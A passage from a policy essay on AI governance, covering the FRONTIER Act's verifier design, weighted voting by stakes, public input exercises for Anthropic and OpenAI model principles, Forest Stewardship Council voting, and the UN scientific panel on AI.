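| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The bill provides no central fund, so presumably the developer |
| Who sets the fee? | The plant and auditor | Researchers, at a flat rate in the first year | The bill does not say |
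| Does anyone repeat the work? | Rarely | Colleges, for a random 20% of readings | The under secretary may order it |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No such rule |
| Can a bad auditor lose its licence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bill's rules on who chooses and pays the verifier resemble those of the system that failed, but the bill has two advantages. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The under secretary could also order another assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. But the bill does not make these repeat checks random or regular, and does not require a different verifier to carry them out.

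Congress could bring the bill closer to the experiment without redesigning it. The under secretary would already collect registration fees from large developers. Developers could pay a further fee into a fund for verifiers, and the under secretary could assign a verifier to each developer. The assignments would have to be long because verifiers need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors learning a client's books.

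### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and is too hard to measure. It wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who can improve their methods and who lose their licences if their work is poor. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom has a stake in the idea. One of its staff says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that Fathom developed it.

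The argument about flexibility is a good one, because a law that named today's tests would soon require verifiers to use outdated ones. But competition among Gujarat's auditors also drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Verifiers compete to give customers what they want, and a developer may want a quick and favourable report. If a public body chose the verifier, verifiers would have more reason to compete on accuracy.

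Fathom expects real-world results to keep verifiers honest, but catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. Suppose verifiers wrongly approve five developers, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none occurs in three years is

0.98¹⁵ = about 74%.

The verifiers would probably have a perfect record while doing bad work. The under secretary could revoke a licence before anything went wrong, but would need evidence beyond the verifiers' own reports.

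There may also be too few verifiers for much competition. Verifiers would need people who understand the most advanced models, but many of those people have worked for developers, and verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry. The bill lets verifiers subcontract to specialists, which would help. But if only two or three verifiers qualified, the under secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence and leave developers without a replacement. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first verifier with spare capacity was licensed, so it would never take effect if nobody qualified.

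Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, how independent they are and what keeps others out. These reports could reveal a failing market, but Congress would have to pass another law to change how developers choose and pay verifiers, unless the under secretary could do it by regulation.

### The case for government review

A government reviewer would not depend on developers for business. It could also see reports on every developer, share classified information with its staff, and answer to elected officials for how it weighed benefits against risks. These are strong reasons to prefer a public body for a decision that could expose millions of people to harm.

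They do not guarantee good reviews. Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspection had worked poorly, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because it had too few staff of its own. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Ministers or agency heads could also press it to approve a model for political reasons.

A government could combine the two by letting private verifiers do most of the checks while its own team repeated a random sample of them. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, and because they could never audit the same plants themselves, they had no reason to please the owners. A small federal team could do the same for the repeatable parts of an AI assessment. This seems a better use of scarce public experts than having them review everything.

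### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

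A single national standard would spare developers from hiring different auditors for different states. It would probably also prevent a state from testing whether the Gujarat design works for AI, since assigning an auditor to a developer would impose a new duty on the developer.

California legislators have considered two other approaches. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies, and being certified would have helped them defend themselves in some lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed enrolling AI auditors with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills dealt with who could act as an auditor, but they left the choice of auditor to the company.

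The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. In September, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

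### The six questions for the FRONTIER Act

Congress would create the verifiers' role and a federal official would license them. This would give them a clearer public mandate than METR or Apollo gets from a contract with a developer.

Auditors would have to prove their technical qualifications to get a licence. The under secretary would need enough expertise to recognise a weak application, and could appoint expert panels to help.

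The bill's greatest strength is that it would give verifiers access rights that today's evaluators lack. Developers would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw.

**Who could pay or dismiss them?** The developer would hire and pay the verifier, and nothing in the bill stops it from hiring a different one later. The under secretary could also put a verifier out of work by revoking its licence.

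**Whom would they represent?** Verifiers would have to consider benefits and risks to the public, but the bill gives the public no part in choosing verifiers or deciding how to weigh the two. The public would see redacted reports. Harms below the catastrophic threshold would not count, so a system that wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did, would probably fall outside a verifier's remit.

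A verifier could recommend changes but could not order them or block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A developer that disobeyed could face a fine of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke the order could go to prison.

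No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Developers would gain some protection from arbitrary orders, but the government would have few tools to deal with a serious danger that was not yet imminent. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Under the current bill, if a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. It would not have to adopt the verifier's recommendations unless the under secretary's rules required it.

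## Giving people a say in proportion to what is at stake for them

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and the people exposed to those risks would have no vote. Giving everyone one vote each would include them, but if an AI system slightly helped millions of people and badly harmed a few thousand, the millions could outvote the few thousand every time.

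As another remedy, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defend the proportionality principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). It adds to the all-affected principle by specifying how much of a say each person should have, in proportion to what is at stake for them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the older principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that everyone must approve what touches everyone.

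Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a person's stakes in a decision by its effect on her flourishing, so strong feelings about it do not give her large stakes, and neither does a large sum of money by itself. Equal voting is then a special case of the principle that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes. It suits national elections because citizens have roughly similar stakes in them. People unaffected by a decision get no vote on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people already follow the principle in many places. For example, towns decide local matters, and each person decides alone what to believe, because nobody else has a comparable stake.

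### Equal respect and autonomy

Supporters of democracy often argue that equal respect requires equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this is true only when people have roughly equal stakes. Otherwise, they say, equal votes are disrespectful because they give people who are hardly affected power over those with the most to lose.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not support every kind of unequal voting. They reject the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, arguing, much as Estlund does, that knowledge does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still have more influence than others if they persuade voters with good reasons, since the voters then make the decision themselves.

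A second argument is based on autonomy, or control over one's own life. If the whole population voted on every detail of everyone's life, people would have equal autonomy but very little of it. They would have more if each person had the most power over the decisions that matter most to her.

Angell and Huseby (2020) illustrate this in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* with three people who vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each person instead has more than half the voting weight on the proposal that matters most to her, all three pass.

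### The weighted-majority theorem

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's third argument is that proportional votes lead to good outcomes, and they support it with a theorem. Suppose that people are choosing between options x and y. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under x, and let f convert that measure into moral importance. Each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

which is the size of the difference that the choice makes to her. If f is linear, a gain of one unit counts the same whoever receives it. If f is concave, the gain counts for less when the person who receives it is already well off.

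If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher total of f(I). Someone who does better under x adds f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) to the votes for x, and someone who does worse adds f(I(y)) − f(I(x)) to the votes for y. Subtracting one side from the other gives

votes for x − votes for y = sum of f(I(x)) − sum of f(I(y)).

Weighted voting also prevents a well-known fault of ordinary majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. It ranks every option by a single total, so it cannot produce such a cycle. However, officials have to work out the weights separately for each pair of options, because a person may have a great deal at stake in whether a company releases a model at all and almost nothing in whether it does so in May or June.

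### Ninety small gains and ten large losses

Suppose that deploying an AI system would give 90 people a gain of 1 each and 10 people a loss of 12 each. If everyone has one vote, the deployment passes by 90 to 10. If votes are weighted by stake with a linear f, it fails by 120 to 90, because each of the 10 losers has 12 votes.

With a concave f, the result also depends on how well off people are to begin with. In the table's example, f is the square root and the 90 winners all start at 25.

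| Form of f | Where the 10 losers start | Weight in favour | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Anywhere | 90 | 120 | Rejected |
| Square root | 25, the same as the winners | 8.9 | 13.9 | Rejected |
| Square root | 16, worse off than the winners | 8.9 | 20.0 | Rejected by more than two to one |
| Square root | 100, much better off | 8.9 | 6.2 | Approved |

Robodebt shows how much these choices matter. Leaving aside the cost of running the scheme, every dollar the government wrongly took from a recipient was a dollar saved for taxpayers. If officials had measured interests in dollars and used a linear f, recipients and taxpayers would have tied. A concave f would have favoured the recipients, because they were generally poorer and because each of them lost a large amount while each taxpayer gained very little.

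The theorem does not prove that the highest total is the right goal. If 130 people each gained 1 and the same 10 people each lost 12, the system would pass by 130 to 120 under a linear f. Someone who thinks nobody should suffer a severe loss so that many others can each gain a little would object, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. A more sharply curved f would protect the ten better, but someone would have to choose how sharply it curves.

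Angell and Huseby object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey build one theory of justice into the weights before anyone has voted on it. People disagree about justice, and settling such disagreements is one of the main purposes of democracy. This is a strong objection, although a legislature could partly meet it by first voting on f with equal votes. Angell and Huseby also claim, less convincingly, that two equally well-off people would get equal weights even if a decision transformed one person's life and barely affected the other's. But the weight in the theorem depends on how much each person's position would change, so the first person would get a much larger weight.

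The theorem also assumes that people know which option is better for them. In the linear example, if two of the ten losers wrongly expected to gain, the deployment would pass by 114 to 96. Weighted voting gives more weight to the mistakes of the people with the most at stake, so those people especially need good evidence. Many Robodebt recipients could not have voted in their own interests because they did not know how the department had calculated their debts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that well-designed public deliberation would correct such mistakes.

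### A separate weight for each decision, or an equal total for everyone?

Angell and Huseby support weighting votes in proportion to people's stakes but would set the weights separately for each decision. Someone with a lot at stake in five decisions would have a heavily weighted vote in all five.

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) start from the ideal that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They would give each person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect her. A person with interests in both Australia and the United States might cast half a vote in each country.

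Suppose one AI system assesses a woman's benefits, another her housing applications and a third her job applications, and a different body governs each system. Under Angell and Huseby's rule, her vote on each body would reflect everything she had at stake there. If everyone instead had one vote in total to divide among the bodies, she might have a third of a vote on each, while a neighbour who dealt only with the housing system could use a whole vote there. An equal total would disadvantage people whose lives depend on many automated systems, but it would also limit the influence of an investor who owned shares in all three.

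Angell and Huseby's main counterexample to Goodin and Tanasoca concerns Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia, which gives them an interest in Australian border rules. France is the more powerful country, so Albert already has more power over the world than Brita. To even out their power, Australia would have to give his vote less weight than hers, although its rules matter just as much to him. Angell and Huseby conclude that Goodin and Tanasoca distribute voting power equally for the sake of equality and overlook the purpose of votes, which is to give people control over their own lives.

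For high-impact AI, setting each person's voting weight separately for each decision seems fairer, because people rarely choose how many systems make decisions about them. But giving everyone the same total voting power across decisions has a practical advantage, since anyone who exaggerates their stake in one decision has less left for the others.

### Who measures the stakes?

Whoever measures people's stakes could decide the result before anyone votes. In the linear example, the 90 people who stand to gain lose the vote by 120 to 90. They would win by 90 to 80 if an official recorded the ten losses as 8 each instead of 12. Voters could also cheat by exaggerating their stakes. If the 90 each claimed a gain of 1.4 instead of 1, they would win by 126 to 120.

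Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, warns that asking people about their stakes invites this kind of exaggeration. He would rather give everyone one vote for representatives who deal with many subjects, assuming that people's stakes roughly balance out across them. He accepts that this may fail for a single-purpose body such as a water board. An AI regulator is more like a water board than a parliament, so it could not easily rely on his solution. Goodin also describes schemes that give everyone the same number of points each year to spend on the votes they care about most.

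Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the principle does not require exact measurement, as long as people with more at stake have more power. In the linear example, any weight above 9 for each of the ten losers produces the same result as the correct weight of 12. Officials could often use categories that are hard to fake, such as whether a system will decide someone's claim for benefits.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting still has a purpose when officials already know the stakes, because officials can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a health department may know that patients with a rare disease have a great deal at stake in a new diagnostic system, but not whether they would want it.

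Rough categories make it easier to measure people's stakes, but somebody still has to draw them up. An authority could limit that person's power by publishing the categories before anyone knows how the vote will go and by letting people appeal their classification. In close cases, the result would still depend on who did the measuring.

Some proposals try to avoid having an official measure people's stakes. *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025) considers keeping votes equal but having each citizen state her own claim and then judge everyone's claims before voting, giving more weight to people whom the decision affects more. To stop the deployment in the example, 41 of the 90 winners would have to vote against their own small gain. They might do so if they knew and cared about the harm, but the ten people harmed would depend on their goodwill.

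Another option is liquid democracy, which lets people vote directly or pass their vote to someone else. In *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, Ade, Michelini and Vigiani model voters whose uncertainty about an issue depends partly on their stakes in it. They prove that, in this model, liquid democracy gives more weight to voters with higher stakes, while representative democracy does not. Outside the model, people might pass their votes to a celebrity who has nothing at stake.

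Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that low turnout can have a similar effect by accident, because people with little at stake may not bother to vote. It would be a poor safeguard here, since at least 81 of the 90 winners would have to abstain for the ten to outvote the rest.

### Do unequal votes make people unequal?

Some philosophers think a just society is above all one whose members relate to one another as equals. Two of them, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, hold that this requires equal votes. If one person's vote counts twice as much as another's, the first person seems to have power over the second.

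Bengtson (2020) replies in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that people can still be moral and social equals when their votes differ because of their stakes, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. This is persuasive when the weights change from one decision to the next. A man whose vote counts for little on benefits software may have one that counts for a lot on a system his hospital uses, and neither weight implies anything about his intelligence or worth. Brennan's voter exam, by contrast, would publicly label some citizens incompetent.

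The reply is weaker if the same people's votes always count least. A concave f could also cause resentment, because officials would have to classify people by how badly their lives were going. Lebrun, in *Should all votes have equal weight?*, accepts the criticisms of weighted voting but argues that they come from a trade-off people already faced when they chose to vote at all. This seems to overlook that some people may choose voting because it counts them equally.

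### Future people and distant people

People who are not yet born cannot vote, though they may have more at stake in advanced AI than anyone alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the proportionality principle rests on the more basic idea that everyone's interests deserve effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves when they can, and otherwise the power should go to the trustee most likely to understand and pursue their interests.

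Brighouse and Fleurbaey would rely on the electorate as a whole to represent future generations. Most voters have or may have children, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it would be insulting to assume that the rest do not care about the future. But a voter who loves her grandchildren may still underestimate a risk that will arise long after she has enjoyed the benefits. A special trustee for future generations, on the other hand, could have too much power. If 1,000 future people would each lose 1, their trustee would have a weight of 1,000 and could outvote all 100 people in the example. Whoever chose the trustee would then have more influence than the voters.

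It is also impossible to list exactly whom a decision will affect before the vote, because that depends on which option wins. According to Fung and Gray, Goodin argued in earlier work that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds this the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that it defeats the original purpose of determining who belongs in the group that decides. The problem is acute for a general-purpose AI model, which might affect almost anyone.

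Proportional weights reduce this difficulty, because someone with a tiny stake gets a tiny vote. But a million people with a stake of 0.001 each have a combined weight of 1,000, more than eight times that of the ten people who each lose 12. If those small stakes are measured correctly, the theorem implies that the million should prevail. However, a slight error in measuring each stake, repeated a million times, could let the million wrongly outvote the ten.

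In his chapter in the same volume as Goodin's, Mark Warren suggests narrowing the group by basing claims to inclusion on people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. Decisions about food, shelter, education or security would usually count, while trivial inconveniences would not. This would protect the ten from a million people who each save a few seconds, though it might also exclude small benefits that together are worth having.

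Others would give a say only to people whom a law binds, a view called the all-subjected principle. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and that the all-affected principle has to supplement it. The all-subjected principle would have given passengers who boarded the 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia no say in the FAA's certification of the plane, because the certificate placed no legal duty on them, even though few people had more at stake.

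Goodin proposes adding a higher level of government that deals only with matters that cross borders, with representatives elected by everyone affected. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz objects that such votes could undermine a community's ability to govern itself according to its own values. Her objection has less force when a community's decision exposes outsiders to serious danger, because the community is then no longer governing only itself.

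### Should an AI company get more votes or none?

An AI company may gain or lose billions of dollars when a public body decides about its model. The proportionality principle seems to give the company a heavily weighted vote, but the usual rules on conflicts of interest would stop it from voting at all.

A company's claim to a say is smaller than it looks, because a company has no flourishing of its own. Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that a firm's stakes are those of the people in it. He adds that nobody can simply add up these stakes in an American firm, because its members' interests conflict. An engineer who would lose her job has a very different stake in a decision from a shareholder who would lose a hundredth of his savings.

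Some of those people are very rich, and Angell and Huseby admit that wealth can increase a person's stakes. They reply that other people usually have stakes on the other side, and that a large sum of money does not always represent a strong interest. They also consider autonomy more important for people who have little of it. A few poor people who would lose a site that is central to their way of life may therefore outweigh a billionaire who would lose a fortune. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's concave f has a similar effect. If f is the square root, someone who falls from 10,000 to 9,900 gets a weight of about 0.5, while someone who falls from 16 to 4 gets a weight of 2, even though the first person loses about eight times as much.

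These replies reduce the company's share of the vote but do not explain why anyone should recuse themselves. To explain that, we need to distinguish representing an interest from judging impartially. The earlier choice between stopping a system and letting it go ahead depended on the chance of harm, the size of the harm and the cost of delay. The company's staff and investors would bear some of the cost of delay, so they can legitimately ask for it to be counted. But that does not entitle them to estimate the chance of harm, because that chance is the same whoever profits from the launch.

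The company's people can therefore argue their case openly and may deserve a modest share of any vote on how to weigh the harm against the delay. They should supply evidence about the chance of harm but not vote on the estimate. Similarly, a party to a lawsuit may have more at stake than anyone else in the courtroom but cannot sit on the jury. The FDA's industry representatives had a similar role, since they could speak but not vote.

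The same distinction applies to people whom a system may harm. A man who lost his benefits because of a faulty calculation has a strong claim to representation, but his experience may lead him to overestimate how often the system fails. His vote should carry a lot of weight in deciding how much such failures matter, but impartial people should measure how often they happen.

A body that casts a single vote to approve or reject a system cannot separate these tasks, because each member's vote combines her estimate of the danger with her view of how much is acceptable. It could vote on the estimate first, without the interested parties, and then let representatives of the affected groups decide what to do about the danger. The separation would never be complete, because testers make value judgements when they decide what counts as a failure. The representatives would therefore need to be able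 to question the testers about those choices.

Votes are also only part of a company's power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would count threats, manipulation, reputation and the strength of organised groups as part of a person's share of power. They admit that nobody could adjust votes precisely to offset such influence, so they would restrict that influence directly where possible. Christiano points out that in bargaining, the side with less at stake often has more power because it can more easily walk away. A company that can sell its model elsewhere may be able to press a small country into accepting weak safeguards, even if the company has no vote and the country's citizens have far more to lose.

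## Choosing representatives: public panels, forest certification and the UN panel on AI

Measuring everyone's stake in a decision is difficult, so institutions that want affected people to have a say usually use simpler methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how AI models should behave. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives organised interests fixed shares of the vote. The United Nations had governments appoint 40 experts from around the world to a scientific panel on AI.

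### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that its staff compiled. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out what would happen if members of the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This excluded many people who never use chatbots but may still be affected by them.

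Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127, and the researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be

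0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

About 79% of all participants would have supported that statement, but its score would have fallen below the cut-off of 0.723. The scoring gave the smaller group some protection, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose this cut-off partly because they thought a list of similar length would be more likely to work in training.

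The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, so it is uncertain how much the participants influenced even the experimental model.

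They had much less influence over Anthropic's products. The company's 2024 model card for Claude 3 records that Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The company was not obliged to add any of the principles.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

For a broader exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

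These participants ranked possible answers to prompts instead of writing principles. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant received between 5 and 20 of them, with four answers to each. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

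The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

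OpenAI published the data and was open about most of these limits. It still presents the method as a way for the public to influence its models. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it is investing in mechanisms like this one "to help keep humanity in control". This is a large claim, because the company can decline to follow the survey's results.

### Small groups with a lot to lose

A random sample gives each group weight according to its size, whatever the group stands to lose. Suppose that 20 of Anthropic's participants had a disability that would make a proposed principle harmful to them, and that all 20 belonged to the smaller voting group, which had 386 members. If those 20 rejected the principle, everyone else in their group accepted it, and 95% of the larger group accepted it too, the score would be

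0.95 × (366 ÷ 386) = 0.90.

The principle would pass easily. The software forms groups from people's votes across many questions, so the scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many of them. People who share one serious problem may have little else in common, in which case the scoring would not protect them.

Rarer groups may be missing altogether. If one person in 1,000 depends on some feature of a model, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

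0.999^1000 = about 37%.

Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting more people with a lot at stake. They would then have to decide who those people are, which brings back the difficulty of measuring stakes, though in a milder form.

Both exercises were also consultations, in which an organisation promises at most to listen, rather than binding votes, whose results it must accept even if it dislikes them. Anthropic came closer to a binding vote because the participants' scores largely determined what went into the experimental constitution, although customers were not using the resulting model.

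OpenAI had a reason for keeping the final decision. Its participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Looking at 20 prompts is poor preparation for settling that question. Courts give jurors, who also start out unprepared, evidence and time. OpenAI could do the same for its panel and then let the panel's vote decide a few well-defined questions.

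### How the Forest Stewardship Council divides its votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for well-managed forests and lets companies that meet them label their wood. Timber firms, conservationists, trade unions and Indigenous peoples want different things from a forest, and the FSC's rules give each side a guaranteed share of the vote.

FSC members join an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Each chamber has a Northern half, for members from high-income countries, and a Southern half for the rest. The two halves have equal voting power however many members they have. A motion at the General Assembly needs a majority in every chamber. A timber company therefore cannot take over the assembly by persuading 100 other companies to join, because they would all be dividing the same share of the vote.

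The value of one person's vote depends on how many others she shares it with. Individual members can together hold at most 10% of the votes in their half of a chamber, and organisations hold the rest. Individuals in one half therefore share at most

50% × 10% = 5% of the chamber's votes.

Each has 0.05% of the vote if there are 100 of them, and 0.5% if there are only 10. These shares don't depend on what each person has at stake, so a retired academic in a small sub-chamber could have ten times the vote of someone in a crowded one who lives in a forest the standard covers.

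Someone also has to set each chamber's share of the votes. The FSC first gave economic interests a quarter and let social and environmental interests share the other three quarters, then moved to three equal chambers. Supporters could defend either division, and no theory of fair representation establishes which is correct.

### Does the design prevent domination?

The voting rule stops one chamber from outvoting the others, but it also makes change difficult. If the whole Southern half of a chamber votes against a motion, support in that chamber cannot exceed 50%, so the motion fails. Any of the six sub-chambers can block a motion this way if all its members vote against it.

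Such a veto helps whoever prefers the existing rules. If an AI council with similar chambers had to approve each system before its release, affected people could block a dangerous one by voting together. But if systems could run until the council voted to stop them, developers could keep a dangerous one running the same way. The choice between those rules might matter more than how many votes each group had.

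The FSC's critics have focused on what happens outside the assembly. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018, complaining that the FSC applied its standards inconsistently, especially where governments were weak. Greenpeace had a vote on the standards but little control over the firms that check whether forests meet them. Forest managers choose and pay those firms, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors.

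Most FSC-certified forest is in Europe and North America, although Southern members have half the votes. This suggests that equal voting power has not produced equal benefits. It does not prove that Northern members dominate, since land ownership, audit costs and demand for certified wood also affect who seeks certification.

Chambers also favour people who are already organised. An environmental group can join the FSC without showing that forest dwellers chose it to speak for them. In an AI council, developers would easily fill their seats, but people who had wrongly received debt notices from a benefits system might not know that others had too. During Robodebt, the Australian Council of Social Service, which was also not elected by the people affected, could have spoken for them.

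### How the UN filled 40 seats

In August 2025 the UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required Secretary-General António Guterres to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to select them for their expertise while balancing regions, genders and disciplines, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two could share a nationality or affiliation, and none could work for the UN.

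More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, as Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has one member on the panel, as does Cabo Verde, with about half a million. The members do not act for their countries, so this is easier to defend than it would be in a parliament. A wide range of experience can also help them notice problems. In their report, they warn that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A panel drawn only from the countries that build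 most AI models might easily have overlooked this.

The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections. The United States, which voted against along with Paraguay, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Governments voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject one person and still support the other 39.

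The US government also complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit, because the criteria the UN published, such as expertise and balance, are so broad that they leave much discretion to whoever picks 40 people out of 2,600.

### Evidence from scientists, policy from governments

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and brought together all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel presents its evidence there but may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

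At the United Nations briefing that launched the panel's report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the lack of recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

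This division of labour avoids the expert/boss fallacy, since the scientists claim no right to decide. It also gives governments technical advice that many of them badly need. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found little evidence on whether existing governance measures work, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

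However, the way the panel reaches agreement may hide information that governments need. Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. Suppose half of them put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other half put it at 10%. They could all agree that it was at least 1%. A government that would act at 5% might then do nothing, although half the panel thought the chance was 10%. A report that gave both estimates, with the reasons for each, would be more useful to that government.

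### Is the panel independent of companies and states?

A week after the panel's report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. The report names the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation with roots in the technology industry. It does not give the amounts or conditions of their support, or include declarations of the members' own interests. These details matter because members' backgrounds include the private sector and government, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

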